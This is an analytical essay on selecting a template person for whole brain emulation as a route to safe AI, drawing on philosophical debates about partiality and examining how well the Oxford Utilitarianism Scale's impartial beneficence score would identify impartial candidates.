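# Measuring impartial beneficence to choose whose mind an AI should copy

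## Why the choice of person matters when a mind is copied

Whole brain emulation, or brain emulation for short, is a proposed technique for building a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet done it for a human being or for any other mammal. Some people who work on AI safety take an interest in it because it might yield a powerful digital mind without anyone first having to write down what that mind ought to value. The copy would start out with the values of its template, the person whose brain supplied the model. (The word also covers a person whose values engineers train an AI to follow by some other route.)

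A template passes on a whole character, however, and most people are partial, meaning that they give extra weight to people related to them in some way, such as family, friends or compatriots. One answer is to look for a less partial template. Psychologists have questionnaires for something close to the opposite trait, impartial beneficence, which is the view that one ought to promote everyone's welfare equally, even at great personal sacrifice. Whether anyone could sensibly choose a template by such a score depends partly on facts about brains and computers, but mostly on facts about people and tests.

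### What brain emulation is and how far off it is

An AI can imitate a person without emulating her. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. The report calls this a simulation because it matches only the outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it should keep behaving like the original in situations nobody recorded. This difference matters a good deal for values, because a model of the diary would repeat whatever the diarist wrote about loving all mankind,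 while an emulation would do what she would actually do if she controlled a great deal of money or computing power.

To copy a mind, researchers record the activity of living neurons. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace the wiring. They then fit a model to the recordings and the wiring, and check its predictions against recordings they held back.

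This has begun to work for small animals. The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have complete wiring maps of its brain. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 of those neurons with a single adjustable parameter. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was 91% accurate over 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming. It reached this accuracy even though its neurons stay silent at rest and it leaves out almost all of the chemical signalling that changes how a circuit behaves from hour to hour.

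The human brain has some 86 billion neurons, and work on mapping and recording them has barely started. The largest piece mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and human proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording is even further behind. With probes inserted during neurosurgery, one team could follow up to about 100 human neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Even a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would be very expensive to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image one mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Newer AI methods make far fewer tracing errors, so the cost of correction should fall.

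In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly three to eight years away and a human one "a few decades away". The article draws on Schons, who led the 2025 report, and on Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote it and works at the institute, so it is not an independent check on that report. A researcher known as davidad, whose talk prompted the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, was more hopeful. He described a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". One participant in the dialogue put the chance at about 70% that the proteins in neural membranes, which wiring maps do not show, would be a blocker.

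Emulations that arrive in a few decades may be too late to help with AI. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses whether they could arrive in time to reduce the risks of the first superintelligent systems. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes a program that learns to imitate one person from her behaviour and neural data, and in the limit becomes an emulation of her without anyone slicing her brain. This program also needs a template, so the choice of template could come up sooner than it would with scanning.

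### Copying values instead of writing them down

Anna Salamon described the appeal of emulations in a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. The talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, presented joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that the space of possible values is very large, that most ways of rearranging the world on a grand scale would kill us, and that designing a powerful AI to avoid them takes great precision. Emulations are "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", she said, because they have our values. They could also provide more time for safety work. If the leading project is four years ahead and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years for it.

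*Alignment as uploading with more steps* turns the same idea into an existence proof that a stronger agent can be aligned with a weaker one. If we scan a person and run the copy faster than the original, the copy becomes the more capable of the two but still wants roughly what the original wants. The argument concerns alignment between one agent and one person, so it doesn't need a theory of "human values", a notion the author rejects. The author confidently makes the weak claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but makes the strong claim, that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, only for some people.

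The author lists "protecting my family and friends in particular" among the aims that the original and the copy would share. If an emulation came to control everything, the author expects that it would guard its original and grant her protections and privileges. The scheme is meant to benefit the original in this way, but it would leave everyone else living under a ruler who favours one person.

In ordinary life other people's power keeps favouritism within bounds. An emulation might escape those bounds, for reasons set out in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*: it could run on faster hardware, and its owners could copy it like any other file, so that a single brain might turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers. A manager who hires his nephew does his firm limited damage. If a million copies of the manager allocate most of the world's resources,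 the nephew's family does rather well. (Whether giving extra weight to one's own is a fault at all is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

Partiality is also one of the milder faults a copied person could have. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists inherited human motives as a possible advantage of the technology but adds that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". *3. Uploading*, another forum post, disputes the assumption that people must be aligned with human values simply because they have them. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a workshop where the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the case of a lone bad actor whose emulation becomes all-powerful. Salamon herself showed a slide of marching soldiers and acknowledged that having our values "has its downsides".

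### What proponents have said about whom to copy first

Little has been written about how to choose the first templates. Salamon gives no criterion, but she suggests in her talk that one could "carefully test and retest somebody" by restarting an emulation from the same saved state each time, and then admit it only to narrow roles. Unlike a human candidate, the restarted copy would not remember the previous test. She thought moral objections might rule this out, and the testing would happen only after someone had already been chosen and scanned.

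In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one commenter describes a chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argues that an AI perfectly aligned with him would be an existential risk. The author replies that more than ten people should be emulated, eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms against the rest. Another commenter objects that some emulations might never work out what they ought to value. The author answers that, at worst, the first few batches would have to be "carefully selected for philosophical competence" before the scan, so that a misconception does not become permanent. The commenter finds this somewhat acceptable but frightening, because power corrupts, and predicts resistance from a public whose views such candidates would not represent. The commenter also fears what people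 might do with control of whole galaxies. The author replies that governance could prevent the worst, for instance through regulations and a careful choice of the first batches.

The only criterion the author names for choosing whom to copy is philosophical competence. A person can have that without impartial concern, or the reverse. The author does discuss highly impartial people, but as a possible exception to the rule that only a copy of you shares your values. An emulation of a like-minded friend might serve a committed effective altruist (a member of the movement to do the most good with given resources) about as well as an emulation of himself. Yet the author doubts that such people's values coincide, and remarks in the comments that even very committed utilitarians usually care at least a bit extra about themselves and those close to them. If that is right, selection can reduce partiality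 but is unlikely to remove it.

Even if nobody set rules for whose mind gets copied, some people would be selected over others. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarises the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy in which roughly a thousand people, each copied many times, do most of the work. Employers would pick them for productivity. Hanson expects them to have some welcome traits, such as cooperativeness and a taste for trading with foreigners. But he also thinks that emulations, because they would be poor, may drift towards the values of farming societies, which were less troubled by violence against foreigners, slaves and animals. Oesterheld would let these arguments move his probabilities by single percentage points at most, which seems right for guesses that depend on so many other guesses. Whether or not the forecast is correct, somebody's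 brain will be copied first, and it may be chosen for reasons that have nothing to do with how that person treats strangers.

### The case for selection as a chain of premises

Nobody quoted above sets out a full argument for choosing templates by their impartiality. It would need at least these premises:

1. **The copy keeps the person's values.** If the scan or the model loses whatever in the brain sustains concern for strangers, the template's character hardly matters. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality outside their review, so for now this is an assumption.
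2. **People differ in impartiality.** If everyone favoured their own to the same degree, there would be nothing to choose between.
3. **Psychologists can measure the difference.** A real difference is of no use to a selection committee that cannot see it.
4. **The measure survives candidates who want to pass.** Research volunteers gain little by shading their answers. A candidate for emulation might gain enormous influence, and can guess which answers the committee likes.
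5. **Selection shifts the trait far enough.** The most impartial person in a pool of a hundred may still put her own children far ahead of anyone else's.
6. **No worse trait comes with it.** A person who counts everyone equally might also be readier to sacrifice some of them for a larger number.
7. **The trait lasts in the copy.** It would have to survive long stretches of subjective time and unfamiliar surroundings, probably with a great deal of power.

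The argument depends on seven premises, so doubts about each one compound. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. This figure only illustrates the effect, because the premises aren't independent and each can be partly true. For example, a test that candidates can partly fake may still be informative, and a modest shift may be better than none.

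How strong the argument must be also depends on how the committee would otherwise choose. If it would choose at random or by productivity, even a weak test improves the choice slightly, provided that high scorers are no worse in other respects. If they are worse, a more accurate test does more harm, because it selects the dangerous people more reliably. For someone who hopes to make a single copied mind safe enough to trust with everything, every premise must hold strongly.

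### Measurement terms, with examples

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from psychological testing. The examples here use invented numbers.

An *item* is a single question or statement on a questionnaire. An example is "I would give up a month's pay to save the life of a stranger abroad", answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A person's score is usually the average or sum of her answers to several items.

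The *standard deviation*, or SD, is the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average. If the average is 4 and the SD is 1, someone who scores 6 is two SDs above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 people in 100 score above 5 and about 2 in 100 score above 6.

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose the score correlates at 0.3 with the share of income that people give to charity. People who score two SDs above average will give, on average, 0.6 SDs more than the typical person. Many of them will still give less than the typical person, because at that correlation the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in giving.

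A *factor* is a common source that researchers infer when the answers to a group of items rise and fall together. A questionnaire might have six items, three about giving to strangers and three about harming one person to save several. If people who agree with one giving item tend to agree with the other two, and the same holds for the harm items, but answers on giving don't predict answers on harm, the questionnaire has two factors and needs two scores. A single total would give the same middling result to a woman who would give away her salary and never hurt anyone as to a man with the opposite views.

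*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement error. Errors arise when people misread an item or answer in an unusually warm mood. With a reliability of 0.8, the best guess at the error-free score of the person who scored 6 is 5.6, because only 80% of her two-point lead over the average is likely to be real. With a reliability of 0.5, the best guess is 5. Picking the top scorers from a large pool therefore selects for lucky errors as well as the trait, and luck accounts for more of their lead when the test is less reliable.

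*Validity* is how well a score tracks what it is meant to measure. A tape measure gives very reliable figures for head circumference, but they would be worthless as a measure of generosity. A questionnaire can fail less obviously, if people answer it consistently but describe the person they would like to be. Researchers therefore compare scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as records of donations. The result holds only for conditions like those of the study, so a score that tracks generosity quite well among students answering anonymously for course credit may not track it among people answering to win a place in the scanner.

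## Partiality, parochialism and impartiality

Anyone who wants to copy an unusually impartial person first has to say what counts as one. We can describe impartiality in terms of the weight a person gives to each individual's welfare when she decides what to do. Suppose Anna can spare either her brother or each of ten strangers an hour of the same pain, and she chooses her brother. She has given his welfare at least ten times the weight of a stranger's.

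That extra weight counts as *partiality* if Anna chose her brother because he is her brother, but not if she chose him because he has a weak heart and would have done the same for a stranger with one. *Parochialism* is partiality towards one's own group, with little or no concern for outsiders. Someone who counts a compatriot's pain at ten times a foreigner's is partial, and someone who counts a foreigner's pain at nothing is parochial. *Impartiality* means that a person's relation to oneself makes no difference to the weight.

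These definitions concern reasons, so conduct alone may not show which one fits. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) points out that favouring people close to us can be impartial if we do more good by looking after people we know well. A mother may feed her own baby first because she cares more about it than about other babies, or because she is the person best placed to feed it.

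### Equal weight between whom

A completely impartial person, as Kahane and colleagues describe her, gives no priority to her own good, or to that of her family, friends, compatriots or species. The description combines four kinds of equal weight:

- between oneself and other people;
- between near people and far ones, whether the distance is emotional, spatial or temporal;
- between members of one's own group and members of other groups;
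- between all sentient beings, meaning all beings that can feel.

A person can have some of these without the others. An egoist may care only about himself, and so make little distinction between strangers and his closest relatives. A religious fundamentalist may disregard her own interests entirely for the sake of fellow believers and do nothing for anyone outside the faith. A father may put his own children far ahead of all others, yet give a stranger in Kenya the same weight as a stranger in the next street. Some officials would never give a cousin a job, but would also never spend any money on refugees.

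Impartiality between species is separate from impartiality between people. Kant held that duty extends to all rational beings, which Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, takes to include rational creatures from other planets. Criticising the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, he argues that Kantian ethics is as radically impartial about human welfare as utilitarianism, the theory that we should always maximise total well-being. But a Kantian could count every human being equally and still leave out pigs, whereas a utilitarian includes every being that can suffer. A vegan, meanwhile, might give a pig's pain the same weight as a stranger's and still put her own children before both.

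A person can be impartial without caring much about anyone. A clerk who treats all applicants alike may not mind if they all go hungry. Giving near and far people equal weight allows this indifference, since the weights can all be close to zero, but giving others the same weight as oneself mostly rules it out, because few people are indifferent to themselves.

Generosity without impartiality is more common. People have given their lives for their family, country or religious group. Kahane and colleagues observe that others would risk their lives for a drowning child but see no reason to give up an affluent way of life. They also report that the median charitable gift in Britain was £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many effective altruists pledge to give at least 10% of their income, which on that salary would be about £2,700, or 16 times the median gift. The four most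 popular causes were children, medical research, animals and hospices, none of which focused on poor countries. At least some donors seem to extend their concern to animals more readily than to people on other continents.

### Godwin's fire

In *Political Justice*, the English anarchist philosopher William Godwin imagines a palace in flames and a rescuer who can save only one of the two people inside. They are Fénelon, Archbishop of Cambrai, who has just conceived the idea of his book *Telemachus*, and Fénelon's valet. Godwin argues that we belong to the whole family of mankind and ought to save the life that does most for the general good. He thinks the rescuer should save Fénelon, because the book will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and those readers will go on to improve other people's lives. If the rescuer were himself the valet, he ought to choose his own death. The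 answer would be the same if the valet were the rescuer's brother, father or benefactor, because Godwin sees no "magic" in "the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn an impartial truth.

Godwin then considers the objection that a son owes his father something for years of care. He agrees that kindness deserves a return, but says it deserves the same return from everybody, because the father's merit doesn't depend on whom he helped. He argues that two people with different benefactors cannot both be right to put their own first, since neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other. He answers the objection that we know our friends' virtues best by saying that this may excuse a mistaken preference but cannot make it correct.

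He concedes more about everyday life. As long as society provides for people so irregularly, he thinks there is some case for each person looking after his own wife, children and relations first, so that everyone has somebody to turn to. He allows this only in ordinary cases and "with great caution".

Godwin later softened his view of family feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he wrote in 1800 that one of the book's main errors had been its "unqualified condemnation of the private affections", which he had corrected after reading Hume. He came to think that these affections teach people how to benefit others and can grow into concern for people outside the home. But he never withdrew his verdict on the fire. He compared the rescuer to a judge, who must not let family ties influence a ruling, and wished he had also used the story of Brutus,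 the Roman who had his own two sons executed. Brutus is an odd model for universal benevolence, because although he gave his sons no more weight than other Romans, nothing in the story suggests that he gave Rome's enemies as much weight as Romans.

Godwin's verdict on the fire depends not only on impartiality but also on the assumption that lives differ in worth, and that an author's is worth more than a servant's. (He also ranks people above animals, because he thinks they are capable of a finer happiness.) Someone who rejects this ranking but agrees that personal ties don't justify favouring anyone would have no reason to prefer either man, and might toss a coin. A committee that chose a template simply for being impartial could therefore end up with a ruler who favours no friends but ranks everyone by usefulness.

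### Williams's rescuer

The best-known criticism of impartial ethics is the British philosopher Bernard Williams's reply to Charles Fried, a legal philosopher in the Kantian tradition. Fried had argued that nobody's interests may come first merely because of who that person is, but he admitted that it seemed absurd to make a man flip a coin when he could save either his wife or a stranger at no risk to himself. Williams replied that Fried was wrong to suppose that the rescue needed a justification at all. The man's wife might have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to move him. If he also thinks that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many" (quoted in Smyth, 2018, *Integration and Authority*).

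Williams's argument is about character, not just tact. As Smyth explains it, a loving person has dispositions that move him to act without checking whether he may, and such dispositions are part of having a character. If nothing ever moves a man in that way, we may wonder whether he cares about anything. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* presents Williams's worry as one about alienation. On this account, a man is estranged from those he loves if he responds to them only because a moral principle allows it.

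Smyth defends Williams but thinks he overstated his case in two places. Williams focused on what the husband thinks during the rescue, although a moral theory can recommend habits that work without reflection. He also seemed to object to any attempt to justify the husband's preference, which begs the question against philosophers who want to explain what makes the husband a good one. Smyth keeps the objection that a theory may justify love for particular people in terms that no loving person could use to run his own life.

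### Wolf's saints

In *Moral Saints*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) goes beyond Williams's defence of a man's love for his wife to defend the other things that a very good person might have to give up. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. She describes two types, a Loving Saint, who finds his happiness in the happiness of others, and a Rational Saint, who wants the same things as the rest of us but sacrifices them to duty.

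A saint who is always raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels or learn the oboe. Other interests are hard for a saint to justify even with time to spare. Wolf thinks no plausible argument could show that making an elaborate duck pâté is the best use of the effort it takes. If fine cooking is defensible, it is because we have decided not to test every activity against the good we could do instead, and a saint will never make that decision. When the Loving Saint cheerfully gives up his fishing trip, Wolf wonders whether he ever really loved fishing, and suspects he is "blind to some of what the world has to offer". The Rational Saint can see what he is giving up, but Wolf suspects him of self-hatred or a pathological fear of damnation.

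Wolf criticizes a life in which morality dominates everything. A person could be impartial without living that way, by giving everyone equal weight in the few decisions that affect strangers and spending the rest of her time fishing. Wolf's criticism still applies to impartial beneficence, because that view demands sacrifices that leave little time for personal interests.

In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replies that saints have joys nobody else can know, and that the people we think of as saints fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them. *Hip to Be Square* adds that Wolf's definition misses how complex such people are, and that she should have argued against each type of saint separately. Both replies help answer the charge that saints are dull, but neither shows that a fascinating saint would understand why someone else might want pleasures such as pâté.

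### Impartial reasons for partial love

In 1972, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued against the ordinary limits of moral concern. He moved from the duty to save a child drowning in front of me to a duty to save, if I can, every dying child anywhere, a step that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* call "much-debated". His argument challenges anyone who would ruin a good coat to save the nearby child but would not give the price of the coat to save a distant one. It does not settle whether a father may save his own child first when two are drowning.

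Impartialists also reply to the cases of the father and the husband by separating the standard that makes an act right from the method people use to decide. A husband who rescues his wife without thinking is better by an impartial standard than one who stops to calculate, if he does more good over a lifetime. Smyth cites Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek for this reply, and concedes that a theorist who accepts it largely avoids Williams's problem.

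In the 1980s, R. M. Hare and Peter Railton developed the idea that partiality can be justified on impartial grounds. Hare imagined a being with perfect knowledge and no bias, and argued that it would want ordinary parents to love their own children best, because children do better with devoted parents than with adults who each care slightly about every child in the world. Railton described a husband who spends money on an extra visit to his unhappy wife, although the money would do more good at Oxfam. To be the sort of man who would give the money to Oxfam instead, he might have to become so much less devoted that he would do less good overall. He acts out of love and without calculation, but he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible.

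I doubt this could satisfy Williams completely, because the wife still depends on a calculation coming out in her favour.

 

The reply also depends on facts about human limits. Parents know their own children's needs better than they know anyone else's, and few people can stay devoted to thousands of others. If these facts were different, the same standard could recommend different motives.

### What carries over to a template

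An AI copied from one person's mind might have power over everyone, and much of the usual defence of favouritism would then fail. When each parent puts her own children first, most children have somebody who favours them, which is why Godwin tolerated the practice. If a single mind uses everybody's resources to put its own family first, other families have nobody with similar power to favour them. Parents can also say that they are able to look after only a few children, but this defence is weaker for a mind that could provide for every child.

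Williams's rescuer uses only his own strength to save his wife, so he is not open to the complaint we could make against a coastguard commander who sends the only lifeboat to his own wife and leaves forty passengers in the water. We let judges love their children because a judge can hand a relative's case to a colleague, but an emulation in sole control would have no one to hand such a case to.

The harm from favouritism would depend heavily on whom the mind favours. Suppose a copied mind divides the world's resources among eight billion people, and each doubling of a person's share does that person the same amount of good. The mind then maximises the weighted total of welfare by making shares proportional to weights. If it gives each of 100 friends and relatives a thousand times a stranger's weight, each gets a thousand times a stranger's share, but together they get only about 0.001% of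 the whole. If it gives each member of a nation of one billion people just ten times an outsider's weight, that nation gets about 59%. A parochial mind that gives no weight to outsiders, or to animals, leaves them with nothing.

These invented numbers make favouring family look almost harmless, but they assume that extra resources benefit people less the more they already have. If each extra unit helped the relatives as much as the first, even a slight preference would lead the mind to give them everything. If the mind also favoured all their descendants, and the family doubled every 30 years, 100 relatives would become a billion in about 700 years. A ruler also hands out offices and pardons, so a favoured relative could do far more damage than their share of the resources suggests.

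A mind without attachments could also do great harm with the best intentions. Wolf's saint sacrifices only his own pleasures, such as a fishing trip, but a saint with power over everyone could sacrifice other people's too. Such a saint might see a father paying for his daughter's cello lessons and consider only the vaccines the money could have bought. It might move children to the adults who scored best at raising them. It could do these things without being cruel if it regarded people's love for one another as an error in their moral reasoning.

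An impartialist can answer that this ruler weighs people's welfare correctly but is mistaken about what it consists of. If people's lives go better with their own families and hobbies, then equal concern for everyone includes concern for those things, and the ruler could learn about them by asking. That seems right, but people describe their attachments badly, and someone who has never had any may not know which questions to ask or which answers to believe. Godwin's later view, that private affections teach us how to benefit others, is a reason to want a template who has such affections.

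Williams's doubt about the man whom nothing moves also applies here. A person may treat his wife and a stranger alike because he cares deeply about both, or because he cares about neither. A committee that looked only for even-handedness could not tell the two apart, so it should also find out how its candidates treat the people closest to them.

The case for choosing a template who is impartial between groups and gives every sentient being some weight is therefore much stronger than the case for choosing one who has no favourites at all. The most promising candidate may be someone who loves her family more than other people but would refuse to use public power to benefit them. Many judges do this in court, where colleagues and an appeal court watch them.

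## The impartial beneficence score of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

A committee looking for an impartial person for an AI to copy would probably start with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. This nine-item questionnaire scores people separately on impartial beneficence and on instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means to a greater good. Kahane and colleagues, a team of philosophers and psychologists at Oxford, built it because they thought psychologists had spent over a decade studying only half of utilitarianism, probably the less important half.

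### Why trolley dilemmas were not enough

Most earlier research used sacrificial dilemmas. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Researchers classed the judgment that you should push him as utilitarian because pushing saves more lives, and they counted such judgments to measure how utilitarian people were. Later, several studies found that people with psychopathic traits were more willing to push. This was puzzling because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's welfare, while psychopaths are known for caring only about their own.

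Kahane and colleagues explain this by arguing that the dilemma shows only how willing people are to do harm. Everyone on the bridge and the track is a stranger, and the person who decides gives up nothing. Someone who would push may have weighed all six lives equally, or may simply not mind harming people. In a 2015 study, members of the team compared judgments about such dilemmas with signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to give to people in poor countries and refusal to favour compatriots, and found either no relation or a negative one. The existing questionnaires had the same problem, since nearly all their statements were about harming people or breaking rules.

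The team wrote statements of utilitarianism's unpopular implications instead of describing the theory and asking people whether they agreed with it. They did this because many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they learn what it would demand of them. *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach assumes that people who accept such implications before hearing of the theory would be more likely to accept the theory as well.

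### From 94 statements to nine

The team collected more than 200 items from earlier studies, found that most were variations on the trolley problem, and added statements from the philosophical literature. They then removed repetitive and confusing items, which left 94. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, rated and commented on how well each statement would distinguish utilitarians from other people. Relying mainly on the comments, the team kept 77 statements and reworded some of them.

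Next, 960 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks rated their agreement with all 77 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The team looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Over ten rounds, they discarded statements that belonged to no group, which left 35 statements in four groups. Eleven were about impartial beneficence, nine about instrumental harm, ten about traditional morality (for example, whether some sexual acts are wrong even if they harm nobody) and five about lying and promises.

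The scale leaves out lying and promises because few people, whatever their moral views, think lying is always wrong. It leaves out traditional morality because many secular people who are far from utilitarian reject it, and because the statistical model worked better without it.

The team cut the beneficence group from eleven statements to five, which matters a good deal for choosing a template. Three of the eleven were about favouring near people over distant ones, and the team dropped two of them. One was that helping people in a faraway country is just as important as helping people in your own neighbourhood. Answers to it were only loosely related to answers on the rest. The other was that it would be morally better to save three strangers' children than one's own child, which is the closest statement in the whole set to Godwin's fire. It was also weakly related to the others, and the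 team preferred a more abstract statement of the same idea. These are reasonable grounds if the aim is a short scale with tidy statistics, but only the abstract statement was left to cover the kind of partiality that worries us in a template.

The team tested the result with several measures of how well a model reproduces the pattern of answers, including the comparative fit index. This index is close to 0 if the model does no better than assuming that the statements are unrelated, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The team wanted at least .95. The model with separate factors for beneficence and harm reached .967, whereas a model that combined beneficence, harm and traditional morality into a single factor reached .287. The team had used the same 960 people's answers to decide which statements to keep, which inflates the fit, so they also gave the scale to 282 new people. The fit was just as good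 (.975).

### Scoring one person

In paraphrase, the five statements about impartial beneficence are:

- **Leg:** If losing your own leg is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency, morality requires you to lose it.
- **Kidney:** We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, since a person can be healthy with one.
- **Equal care:** People should care equally about the welfare of every human being on earth, and should not favour those who are physically or emotionally close to them.
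- **Failing to help:** It is just as wrong to fail to help someone as to harm them actively.
- **Money:** It is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that would effectively help people who stand to gain a great deal.

The other four statements concern harming one innocent person to help several, a short period of political oppression for the sake of general happiness, torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing, and innocent deaths as collateral damage. The questionnaire sheet, headed *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, alternates between the two kinds of statement. Each score is a plain average of the answers, which range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

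An imaginary respondent, Ruth, thinks that a stranger's welfare matters exactly as much as her sister's but that nobody is obliged to give up a body part for someone else. She answers 2 to the statement about sacrificing a leg, 2 to the one about donating a kidney, 7 to equal care, 4 to failing to help and 6 to money. These answers total 21, so her impartial beneficence score is their average, 4.2. She answers 1, 2, 1 and 4 to the harm statements, which average 2.0.

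Among the 282 people in the second sample, the average impartial beneficence score was 3.65, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.20. Ruth's score is therefore a little under half an SD above average. About a third of that sample scored above the midpoint of 4, and 16% scored 5 or more.

### Agreement with other measures

The team tested whether the score would predict answers to more detailed questions about impartiality. They gave the same 282 people three short stories in which someone chooses a narrow good over a greater one, and asked them to rate how wrong that choice was. The stories were about making a sacrifice for distant strangers, making a sacrifice to prevent harm to animals, and favouring one's own country when giving to charity. Most people were lenient, and the average rating was 2.34 out of 7. The ratings correlated at .50 with the impartial beneficence score, which therefore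 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in them. The harm score was practically unrelated to the ratings (.07).

Participants also read a paragraph that set out utilitarianism in full, including the claim that our own families never count for more than anyone else, and rated how much they agreed with it. Their agreement correlated at .37 with the impartial beneficence score and much more weakly with the harm score. It correlated at only .27 with how they judged the stories, compared with .50 for the scale, which supports the decision not to ask about the theory directly.

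Participants also imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who scored higher on impartial beneficence said they would give more (a correlation of .40). Participants answered everything in one sitting and donated no real money, so the correlations mainly show that people are fairly consistent in what they say.

The two scores were nearly independent, with a correlation of .14 among these 282 people and .04 among the original 960. Among moral philosophers, the correlation was .75. The team emailed the scale to the mailing lists of several ethics institutes, some with utilitarian leanings and some conservative, and received usable answers from 81 people, more than half of them graduate students. Those who called themselves more utilitarian tended to score higher on both impartial beneficence (a correlation of .73) and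 harm (.69).

Templates recruited from the public who score two SDs above average on impartial beneficence will on average be about 0.3 SDs above average in accepting harm. Philosophers who score two SDs above the average philosopher on impartial beneficence will on average be 1.5 SDs above the average philosopher in accepting harm. This is a worry if people with high harm scores make dangerous rulers.

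Kahane, Everett and colleagues, in *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, offer two explanations for the link and don't choose between them. Systematic reflection may lead people to accept both parts of utilitarianism or to reject both. Or some people may come to the theory because they were always suspicious of rules against harm, and others because they began with sympathy for all sentient beings and reluctantly accepted the rest. They point out that some forms of Christianity and Buddhism combine concern for all with a refusal to harm the few, so the link isn't logically necessary. But if reflection tends to produce the link, a copied mind that starts out like an ordinary kind person and has centuries to think might end up with a philosopher's profile.

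### What a high score means

A factor loading measures how closely the answers to one statement follow the factor shared by all the statements in the group. Like a correlation, it would be 1 if the answers followed the factor perfectly. The table gives the loadings Kahane and colleagues found in their two samples, along with the answers of Ruth and a second imaginary respondent, Tom, who believes that we owe one another enormous sacrifices but that everyone should put family first.

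| Statement | Loading (960 people) | Loading (282 people) | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | .71 | .68 | 2 | 7 |
| Kidney | .78 | .74 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal care | .44 | .38 | 7 | 1 |
| Failing to help | .47 | .50 | 4 | 6 |
| Money | .56 | .57 | 6 | 6 |
| **Score** | | | **4.2** | **5.2** |

The statement about equal care has the weakest loading in both samples, and the one about the kidney has the strongest. Going by the squared loadings, the common factor accounts for 55–61% of the variation in answers about the kidney but only 14–19% of the variation in answers about equal care. High scorers therefore mainly share the belief that morality can demand a great deal of a person, including parts of the body. The score is a plain average, so equal care still makes up a fifth of it, but we can infer rather little from a high average about how someone answered that statement. Tom rejects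 impartiality outright but is in roughly the top sixth of the population for impartial beneficence, and a committee that went by the score would prefer him to Ruth.

The leg and kidney statements make this worse because neither specifies who needs the help. A mother who pictures her own son as the person in need can agree with both as strongly as possible without caring about strangers at all.

Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that three of the five statements are about self-sacrifice and only one is about strangers versus people close to us. (*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* sorts them the same way.) They argue that these are not really separate matters for a utilitarian, because favouring oneself and favouring one's family both depart from giving everyone equal weight. They also note that scores correlated with all three stories, including the one about giving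 priority to one's own country. But they accept that the two kinds of partiality may have different psychological sources in ordinary people, and they call for more research. I think their argument justifies the definition of impartial beneficence but not the use of the score to choose a template, since people who would give up a great deal of their own may still give it all to their relatives.

Even the equal care statement is a poor match for what a committee should want. A candidate who loves her family best but does not favour them in her public decisions would lose points, because she would have to reject the claim that people should not favour those who are emotionally close to them. The statement also covers only human beings, so a respondent who gives animals no weight could get the maximum score of 7.

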